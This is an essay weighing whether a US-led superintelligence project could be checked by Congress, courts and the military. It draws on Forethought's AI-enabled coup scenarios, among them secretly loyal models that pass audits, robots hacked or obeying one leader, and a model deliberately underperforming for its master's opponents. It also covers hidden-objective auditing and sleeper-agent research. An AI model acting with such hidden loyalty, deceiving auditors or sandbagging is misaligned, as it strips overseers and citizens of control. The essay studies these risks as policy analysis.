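# Would a US superintelligence project that won the AI race stay legitimate?

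## The proposed US project and the case that existing institutions can govern it

Some writers on AI policy expect, or hope, that the United States government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. If the US project won the AI race, no other country or company would have such a system, and a small number of officials would decide what the system worked on. Today, many people can say no to anyone in the US government, including judges, congressional committees, voters, and generals who decline an order. The dispute over the project is largely about whether they could still do so once the project had won.

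Winning the race might matter so much because a small lead could become a very large one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, including AI research. A developer with AGI could therefore set many copies of it to designing the next system, which would then do the research better still. Researchers call the resulting burst of very fast progress an intelligence explosion. A competitor who trails by six months when it begins could be too far behind to catch up when it ends. The leader might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate every other actor in the world.

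On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "AI", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The order makes official US terminology confusing because it applies the new name to existing technology. It does not mean that anyone in Washington has built superintelligence in the older sense.

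### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known description of a government AGI project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expects the US government to respond to AI as it did to Covid in early 2020, when officials dismissed the threat for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP almost at once. The trigger might be a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI labs. He thinks some form of government AGI project, which he calls The Project, will be running by 2027 or 2028.

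The Project need not involve nationalisation in the ordinary sense, though he does not rule that out. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). The labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, which would deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide some oversight and trillions of dollars for chips and power. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. To avoid repeating that, he suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials. He concedes that the scheme is unusually private by the standards of weapons of mass destruction, since American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one.

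Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim, that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it, is "not normative, but descriptive". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this recommendation as one of a growing number of calls for deeper government involvement in securing AI research.

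### What existed by December 2026

Nothing on the public record by early December 2026 amounts to The Project. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essay's predictions with events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones were off course: the labs had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and export controls had loosened. In early November, Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, was still trying to persuade the American left to demand nationalisation of the AI companies, which suggests that it had not yet happened.

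The government has, however, gained considerable influence over the labs by looser means. Early in 2026, during a contract dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, reportedly to make the company hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. In June, Trump signed an order letting developers show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies before release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) stressed that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. But according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by July the administration was dictating which companies could use certain new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That account relies on a CNBC report with two unnamed sources,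 and the White House calls participation voluntary.

Little of this has been published. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is one page long. It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump described it as "morally binding", which, as Basu put it, means the companies police themselves. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, whose name sounds like The Project, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated job, though, is to coordinate federal efforts, and Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

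All this looks more like the rival forecast in *Soft Nationalization*, an essay that argues against expecting a new Manhattan Project. The AI industry has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, so merging it under the state would be legally, politically and practically hard. The government would instead add one form of control after another until it had as much as it wanted. Part-ownership could be one form. In June, Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" with the AI companies (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026), and Washington already holds equity in 40 companies of various kinds, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026).

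Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong. But if control comes gradually, through an unpublished framework that everyone describes as voluntary, Congress has much less to amend and courts have much less to interpret than if a statute created the project, as in his version.

### The argument from tested institutions

Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge for several reasons. He thinks that only the state can protect the models from Chinese espionage, and that rival startups will not slow down for safety when they need to. He argues separately, in four steps, that the project would not become a tyranny.

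The argument begins with the claim that superintelligence is military power. Aschenbrenner expects it to make the entire US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks that a lead of months could decide a war. He compares it throughout to the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and this one does obscure how superintelligence could affect domestic power. A warhead is of almost no use to a president who wants to arrest a judge or run a ministry, but superintelligence might help with both. The first claim still holds, since a technology that helps its holder against both foreign armies and domestic opponents is more dangerous than Aschenbrenner's comparison implies, but the later steps of the argument become harder to defend.

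The second step is that if a company built superintelligence on its own, its chief executive could plausibly overthrow the US government. Aschenbrenner asks the reader to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. The special governance structures at AI labs do not reassure him because, he writes, they collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He is presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

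The historical premise is that the US military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country, but does neither because courts, laws, elections and professional norms restrain it and generals refuse illegal orders. These restraints have lasted for hundreds of years. The US does not rely on private firms with rival arsenals to keep its nuclear weapons in check.

He therefore concludes that the chain of command that has proved itself with the most dangerous weapons should control superintelligence too. He calls the argument "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer who trusted long-tested institutions over schemes designed from scratch. On this view, the radicals are those who would bet on benevolent CEOs. The argument is also meant to hold "regardless of the Administration", because it relies on the offices and the rules around them,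 not on the president being a good person.

The American record of civilian control strongly supports this argument, and no company board has a comparable record. But the record is evidence about the future only while whatever produced it remains in place. Aschenbrenner's list includes both rules and people, and the rules depend on the people. A court order, for example, restrains an army because enough officers will act on it. In a footnote, he says a chief executive could stage a coup without the cooperation of the lab's employees, since AI would have taken over most of their work by then. He does not apply this point to the government project. If automation lets a chief executive do without staff, it could also let a president do without officers, which would remove the safeguard described in the third step.

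Near the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner asks how the checks and balances will work and what a sane chain of command looks like, and answers, "Scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out." He offers little beyond a role for Congress, Senate confirmation, and the hope that allied governments in the coalition would act as a check. One section heading reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". His defence is best read as an argument that existing institutions are a better starting point than a startup's bylaws, though somebody still has to design the rest.

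### The securitisation objection

Some critics think the damage begins earlier, with the decision to describe AI as a matter of national survival. They draw on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars developed in the 1990s. According to this theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with enough standing declares it a threat to the existence of something, usually the state, and the audience agrees. Measures that would be unthinkable in ordinary politics then start to look necessary. The Covid response that Aschenbrenner takes as his model is a good example.

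In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears applied the theory to ten attempts to persuade states that something endangered all of humanity, from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. Some at least partly succeeded, including the one about the ozone hole. Where attempts failed, the great powers had generally put national survival first. For example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but the plan failed because of mutual distrust.

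Critics of *Situational Awareness* see the same pattern in it. The essay treats China, rather than the technology, as the main threat and American supremacy as the remedy. If officials accept that view, they will race, China will respond, and the forecast will have helped cause the race it predicted. A lead would not necessarily allow time for caution, as Aschenbrenner hopes it would, because security establishments can keep racing even when no rival is close. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

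Aschenbrenner would reply that he is describing what governments will do. This answers part of the objection, because if superintelligence is as powerful as he thinks, any government that understood it would treat it as a security matter, regardless of what anyone argued. But he also advocates The Project in the chapter. He calls it the only sane option, says an earlier start would be better, and writes partly for people who could bring that about. Events since 2024 do not settle the matter. The White House now uses the language of dominance, but the emergency programme has not followed so far.

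On the question of who can say no, the objection is useful mainly as a warning about timing. A project that begins as an emergency measure would probably begin in secrecy and haste, which are poor conditions for building the checks that Aschenbrenner admits are missing.

### Three tests of legitimacy

Philosophers distinguish two senses of political legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to Max Weber, a government is legitimate if its subjects believe it has the right to rule. In the normative sense, it must actually have that right. The normative sense is the one that matters here, because a project with very persuasive AI might be able to convince people it has the right to rule even if it doesn't.

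What confers the right is an old dispute. John Locke looked to the consent of the governed. John Rawls asked whether those in power act under a constitution whose essentials citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse, and republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit ask whether people can effectively contest what the powerful do to them. Three tests take something from each of these without choosing between them:

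1. The holders of power acquired it lawfully and use it lawfully.
2. Other people can still overrule or remove them.
3. Those subject to the power have reason to accept it.

Failure on the second test would be the hardest to notice. The third test applies beyond the United States, because a project that stopped other countries from building superintelligence would exercise power over billions of people who cannot vote in American elections.

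In one hypothetical case, Congress merges the leading labs into a joint venture by law in 2028 and pays for five years of computing in advance. The Senate confirms the president's nominee for director, and the Supreme Court upholds the law. On the day it opens, the project easily passes the first test. It also passes the second, because Congress could still shut it down and the agencies that would enforce the closure do not depend on the project.

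Over the next two years the project's systems take over intelligence analysis, the defence of military networks and most of the auditing of the project itself. Each step is legal. Then a newly elected Congress, alarmed, overrides a veto to order a halt to the next training run. The Senate had a say in appointing the director, but the president decides whether to dismiss the director, and the president wants the run to continue. Congress cannot stop the run by withholding money, because the project has already spent it. The Constitution limits appropriations for the army to two years, which forces Congress to keep deciding whether to have one, but this law contained no such limit. The director reports that the run has stopped, and the only systems capable of checking the report belong to the project.

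## How AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup

In the hypothetical case above, people could still help Congress. An employee could tell a reporter that the training run is continuing, marshals could enforce a court order against the director, and a general could decline to guard the site. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always depended on people like these, whom AI could replace.

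Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, so the dictator needs most of them to at least go along. Tom Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back, because it had military force but could not run the country alone (AXRP podcast, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, August 2025). Davidson has in mind AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots. With enough of it, such a ruler could replace everyone who had stopped cooperating. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group using such AI.

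Aschenbrenner's institutional argument depends on generals refusing illegal orders. Davidson agrees that they would refuse today. He told AXRP that American service members are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so a president attempting a coup would get little help from them. But when a robot replaces a soldier, someone has to decide whom it obeys. Davidson is not confident that current law would rule out an army of robots that simply follow the president, who is commander in chief. He thinks the spirit of the Constitution forbids it. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the Supreme Court tends to go by the text, which was written before robots existed.

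*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have served people largely because they needed people to take part, and that piecemeal automation could end this dependence even if nobody plots to seize power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, for instance, has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Those citizens would also find it harder to resist a leader who did plot a coup.

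### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three things that would let a plotter stage a coup without human help. One is singular loyalty, in which an AI system openly obeys one leader or a small group over the law and institutions. It could arise from fairly ordinary decisions. For example, a military might buy robots to replace soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. Officials want the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. In some of those conflicts, the robots would carry out an illegal order.

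Even if everyone means well, it is hard to decide what such a system should do when a court and a president disagree about the law, or when it lacks the information to judge whether an order is legal. A leader with legitimate authority can offer a simple answer, which is to obey the leader, and an emergency makes that answer easier to accept. Something similar could happen inside an AI project if engineers ask for ethical limits on the system that will replace them and management replies that these would hurt productivity. The result could be a system that will do anything legal, which may well include planting a hidden loyalty in the next model.

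A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden obedience to someone other than those it appears to serve. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI project is the person most likely to create one. An executive who had already replaced most of the researchers with openly obedient AI systems could order those systems to train the next generation of models to behave normally in every test while secretly working for the executive. That generation could train its successor in the same way, and no other human would need to know. Years later, the military might buy weapons that descendants of these models designed. Even if it inspected the weapons thoroughly, it would be doing so long after a check would have been easy.

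The remaining factor is exclusive access, meaning that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. When the authors wrote, many lab employees could use new models with few restrictions, and the public got a guarded version some months later. They expect access to narrow for both groups. Companies have good reasons to keep superhuman hacking or weapons design away from the public, and probably from most staff, but a chief executive or a president can demand an exemption. Automation also replaces the researchers who need the best models for their work. The White House's reported decisions in July 2026 about which companies could use certain new models are a mild early case of officials controlling access. By 2030, the authors estimate, an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Whoever controlled those copies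 could put more labour into military research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now.

Each factor makes the others easier to obtain. Openly obedient AI researchers can plant secret loyalties, as in the executive's case. Someone with exclusive access can ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army, and can hide a loyalty too deeply for anyone else to find. A secretly loyal model can create exclusive access by doing its best work for its hidden master, underperforming for everyone else and giving the master's opponents subtly bad advice.

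### Project Prometheus and the president who hacks the army

Forethought combines all three in a story set in 2030. The US government merges frontier AI development into Project Prometheus and gives Dr Nathan Reeves very broad authority to run it. Once the project has AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he gives the order. Outside testers don't detect the loyalty, because the project's capabilities are far ahead of theirs. The military deploys drones, tanks and communications networks with this loyalty built in. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

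Reeves does not take the job to seize power. He has a worry that many people would share and a tool he can use to address it. The researchers were the last people who could have stopped him by refusing to cooperate, but they had left before there was anything to refuse. The military leaders who would want to stop him at the end cannot countermand the machines. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation of the director as a safeguard, but it would have happened years too early to catch any of this.

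In another scenario, the president stages the coup. The government has again centralised AI development, and a few senior officials, including the president, keep the most advanced hacking capabilities to themselves. Robots are replacing soldiers. When the legislature opposes the president's plans, he hacks a wide range of military systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. He then disbands the legislature.

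Reeves usurps lawful authority, since nothing in his appointment entitles him to command troops, whereas the president abuses authority he already holds. A good enough audit might have exposed Reeves, but it would have found nothing wrong with the president's robots, because they had no hidden loyalty. They would presumably have refused an illegal order, since otherwise the president would not have needed to hack them. His access to the hacking tools may have been lawful until he used them.

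A president could also openly insist that military AI obey the commander in chief. Davidson told AXRP that he does not normally expect heads of state to use secret loyalties, because they can act openly, claiming a legitimate reason for every step and leaving no secret for anyone to discover. They would have to win a political fight instead of solving a difficult technical problem.

### How much force a coup needs

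Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, some with only a few battalions. Davidson explains this with an argument from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. Hardly any soldiers want to fight others from their own country, so each tries to be on the winning side. The plotters' main task is therefore to convince the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. They seize the radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings. Sometimes they call a meeting of commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see if anyone objects. Most of the army may dislike the new regime, but no unit knows that the others feel the same way.

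A plotter with AI could exploit the same uncertainty. Davidson suggests that controlling 10% of the military's AI systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Most past coups took place in countries without robust democracies, so the figure of 200 is weak evidence of how often to expect one in Washington. It is better evidence that a coup takes far less force than a whole army.

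Forethought describes four ways to get such a force. Three of them work only after the military has deployed autonomous weapons:

- The weapons have a flawed command structure, which puts one person's orders above the law.
- A developer has given them a secret loyalty.
- Someone hacks them, which is easier if AI from a single project designed most of them and reused the same software.

The fourth is to build a new force in secret. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a lot of time, so somebody would notice. AI that could design weapons and run automated factories might make both unnecessary. In the paper's example, the government tries to break up a company that dominates industry, and the company's chief executive has robots build thousands of tiny drones to use against officials. A head of state could more easily abuse the procurement system to equip a personal guard.

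AI could also help human soldiers carry out a conventional coup. In one scenario, most officers have come to rely on the same AI adviser, and a small group hacks it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The message would serve the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account.

Backsliding is the removal of checks on a leader's power from within the political system, and at first it doesn't require soldiers. It can end in an executive coup, after which no court or legislature can constrain the leader. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a healthy democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use them against chosen opponents. Loyal AI could replace civil servants who leak or delay, including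 those who run elections. A leader with exclusive access to the AI would also have better political and legal advice than anyone in opposition.

Backsliding has more recent precedents than the other routes and needs the least new hardware. Davidson thinks mature democracies are still very resistant to military coups but noticeably less resistant to backsliding, even without AI. It is unclear how much AI advice would help, because political strategy offers few quick, clear results for a model to learn from. In 2025, Davidson expected AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics.

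### Whether armed forces would hand over their weapons

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that the military routes are much less likely. As an army company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is guarded, offline and operated by people. Today's "AI-enabled" drones still need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. The military also changes slowly. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

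In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects competition to overcome this kind of inertia eventually. If other countries have AI-run armies, a country will need AI to defend itself against them, and every military could end up wholly dependent on it. She is probably right about the direction, but Steckler's examples are good evidence that the change could take a long time. The cavalry gave up its horses about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete.

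Steckler argues against stories in which rogue AI overthrows governments. He writes that the AI would have to want power and be able to defeat or deter armies, and that people would have to be careless enough to let it. Human plotters plainly meet the first condition. A president also depends less on other people's carelessness, since he can order the weapons, influence who controls them and dismiss officials who object.

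The physical obstacles to a rogue AI's takeover apply much better to a president's. A guarded helicopter with no internet connection is as hard for a president to hack as for a rogue AI, so it is implausible that he could take over the army in one stroke until the army changes a great deal. A chief executive who wanted to build a secret drone army would also face the same bottlenecks in factories, materials and machines. The objection is weakest when the command structure is flawed, because a president who can rely on a few automated units near the capital does not need to re-equip 750 bases, provided that everyone else stays in barracks. The objection also does not apply to democratic backsliding.

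Steckler also argues that the worst outcomes are improbable because many obstacles stand in the way, even though each one might be overcome. This is a fair way to reason about rogue AI, but a head of state can overcome several obstacles with one decision. For example, centralising AI development in the name of national security could give them exclusive access, influence over military procurement and an excuse for secrecy.

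If Steckler is right about the pace, a president could have superhuman advisers for several years while still needing human soldiers. Generals could refuse illegal orders throughout that period, as Aschenbrenner expects, so a president planning a coup would do best to wait until AI could replace the soldiers before giving any.

### Whether anyone could detect a secret loyalty

Experiments suggest that whether auditors can find a model's hidden goal depends heavily on what they can access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. Earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that behave well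 until a particular cue appears, had shown that standard safety training can leave the hidden behaviour in place.

These results are encouraging for auditors with full access. But the auditors in the 2025 experiment faced a goal that human researchers had planted, and nobody with much stronger AI was working against them. Reeves would have had the best AI in the world and could have rehearsed every known test. Davidson points out that people who plant a loyalty in a model could teach it to pass an audit if they can read the auditors' code.

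He also thinks a secret loyalty would be very hard to hide today. Models are unreliable, training leaves records, and employees can run their own tests. Someone might invent a better test five years later and try it on a stored copy of the model. Getting the loyalty into weapons would also be hard, because a military would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems on different kinds of equipment. Contractors would review the designs, and the military's security staff would already be looking for sabotage by Chinese spies. A plotter might not know until late in an intelligence explosion whether the scheme would work, and that uncertainty could deter them.

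### Whether the AI would obey the plotter

A plotter has to trust the AI too. Filan suggested to Davidson that anyone who builds a secretly loyal model should be alarmed, because a model that can deceive everyone else for its maker might also be deceiving its maker. The head of an AI company, who already has a comfortable life, may have little reason to accept even a one in 20 chance of handing the world to a machine.

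Davidson replied that a company could have better tests than outsiders do, so a model trained to pass the outsiders' tests might still fail the company's own. He also expects companies to spread their AI widely whether or not they are plotting anything, in which case a loyalty to the boss adds little risk. He accepted that a company with serious doubts about its AI would hesitate to push it into the military, which would make a coup less likely.

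A coup can succeed even if the plotter is wrong to trust the AI. A president might seize power with robots that only appear loyal and lose it to them afterwards, but that would come too late to help the citizens whose legislature he had already dissolved. Solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what the people controlling them intend, would not prevent a coup either, and it would remove one of the plotter's better reasons for caution.

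### Estimates of the risk

When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, Davidson said 10%, "but it's very made up". He named no period, but the episode description for another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), gives the same 10% for the next 30 years. On AXRP, he explained his reasoning roughly. He thinks it likely that a few companies will develop superintelligence and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra power. He is less sure that anyone would take an egregious step, such as planting a secret loyalty, or that the plan would then work. He gave two uncertain steps about 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and added that the total should perhaps be higher because either a company or a president could carry out a coup.

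*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a newer paper by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the chance that they hold and fewer than 25 people end up in control is about 12%. The similarity to Davidson's figure is largely a coincidence, because he was estimating the risk of a coup in one country and did not assume that alignment would be solved.

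Both figures are judgements, since no AI-enabled coup has happened. nonplus describes the 23% as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, all with wide ranges. The two figures are not fully independent either, as the newer one also appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, largely because the government of the company's home country could notice the company's growing power and step in. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. A US national project is meant to prevent the first, but it would also have the president and the leading developer work together, as in the second.

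## Whether one national project is more dangerous than several companies

A national project would also leave the leading AI developer without competitors. When Cotra wrote in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years. A centralised project would merge all frontier AI development, in the US or across the West, into one organisation.

### What a merger would remove

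Engineers at rival labs are among the few outsiders who can judge whether a developer's claims about its models are plausible, and their employers may gain customers by showing that the claims are false. If the labs merged into one national project, these engineers would all work for it. Government auditors would remain, but they could fall far behind the project, as the outside testers did with Dr Reeves's project.

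An army with two AI suppliers can have one company's AI review what the other's has built, so anyone planting a secret loyalty would have to corrupt both. If there were only one supplier, closely related models would write the software and check it, and a single flaw, planted or accidental, could affect the army's drones, intelligence reports and audits at once. A second supplier helps less against AI systems that have dangerous goals of their own. Cotra expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways, and thinks badly misaligned systems might cooperate even across the US and Chinese militaries.

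Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, since a company that holds back loses customers to one that doesn't. A project with no competitors could delay release indefinitely, and newspapers, courts and opposition parties might then have much weaker AI than the president.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make several of these points in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note updated in March 2025. They expect the government to work closely with AGI developers whether or not the companies merge. But a president can't be as closely involved with several companies as with one, so a merger would also make the government and the developer less independent of each other.

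### Racing, theft and AI takeover

The note also gives the case for merging. Companies in a race have reason to skimp on safety, and a single project would end the race between Western companies. Pooling their computers could lengthen the US lead over China, which would give the project time to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is particularly valuable. A single project would also have fewer security systems to defend, and could use the government's best protection against spies. Even if China could still steal the models, fewer criminals and smaller states would be able to.

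Hadshar and Davidson doubt these benefits are as large as they look. Regulation could restrain a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, because labs scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. China might respond to a merger by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the models or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could slow the project, and politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause it. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

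Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising AI development in one project is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but they call this very uncertain. Much depends on how likely AI systems are to seize power for themselves, since centralising might reduce racing and leave more time to prevent that. They put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept everything they say about coups and still favour a merger, provided it would reduce racing. They also think that how well either arrangement is carried out matters much more than the number of projects.

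Aschenbrenner would reply that The Project is coming anyway, but Hadshar and Davidson are not convinced. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, for instance, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government could also meet its security needs through defence contracts, as it does in other industries.

### A company with an overwhelming lead

The case for several companies depends on them staying roughly level, but Cotra thinks an intelligence explosion could put one far ahead. Its AI might be so advanced that nobody could defend against it without relying entirely on that same AI. If the AI obeyed the company's chief executive, the police and the army would depend on a system controlled by someone outside their chain of command. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

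Aschenbrenner's fear of chief executives looks much more reasonable because the checks that rivals provide could disappear within months, just when they mattered most. Cotra adds that it would be hard to keep the companies level on purpose, and that a tighter race would leave them less slack for safety. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would have to verify that companies followed both rules.

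However, nonplus's November 2026 estimate of only about 8% for routes led by company heads assumes that the home government could usually notice and step in. In Cotra's scenario, the government notices too late or can't act without the company's AI. But the assumption is reasonable until soldiers and police depend on the company. If a president misused a national project, nobody could step in the same way, because he already runs the part of the government that would do so. A merger would probably make a coup harder for a chief executive and easier for a president, and nonplus already considers routes that involve a head of government more likely.

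### Bostrom's proposal for open investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies whose shares people, funds and governments around the world could buy, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and could halt their work, but it would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make the promise harder to break, a company could spread its data centres over several countries, which could seize them if the US government broke the promise. Bostrom trusts property rights more than new institutions created for AGI, and expects powerful people who own shares to defend them.

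He also argues that this would be fairer to the rest of the world. If all Americans had an equal stake in a nationalised project and nobody else had any, the global Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The gap is small, and share ownership is a poor measure of control because founders could hold shares with 1,000 votes each, as in his example. Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives would apply to a founder who had most of the votes and exclusive access to the best model.

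Bostrom doesn't choose between one company and several. In his example with one company, the government subsidises it, hinders its competitors and could waive antitrust enforcement, so the company would again have no rival to audit it. The promise not to take the company over would also weaken the government's ability to step in, and the 8% estimate relies on that ability, although regulators could still stop the company's work. With several companies, Bostrom says the proposal is close to the status quo, so the events of 2026 are a reasonable test of how well private ownership protects a company that refuses the government.

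### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

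Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from defence contracts. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The limits had never been much of an obstacle in practice. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If the Pentagon had agreed to keep the limits and then ignored them, Anthropic might never have found out.

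Hegseth relied on two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and was arguing only that it couldn't trust the company. A Pentagon official responded that the designation still stood, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

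The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had already refused in April to suspend the designation under the other statute. It was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motives, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is an industry association that supported Anthropic in the case. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by "nefarious actors". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable.

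Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in late November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The Pentagon has a respectable argument, because voters elect the government but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei himself said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's fear of chief executives should be uneasy about a supplier's veto over the military, even when the supplier uses it to protect civil liberties.

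Having several AI companies helped both the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other vendors. Anthropic had its own money and lawyers, so it could refuse in public and sue, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. The director of a nationalised project who refused the same demand could be fired without the public hearing why. The government would find a private monopoly harder to drop than Anthropic, and so would have more reason to take it over. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic even though other suppliers were available.

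### Safeguards for a centralised project

If the government merges the labs anyway, it could add safeguards to try to restore some of the protection that the merger removed. How much each safeguard would help depends on who could remove it and what they would lose by doing so.

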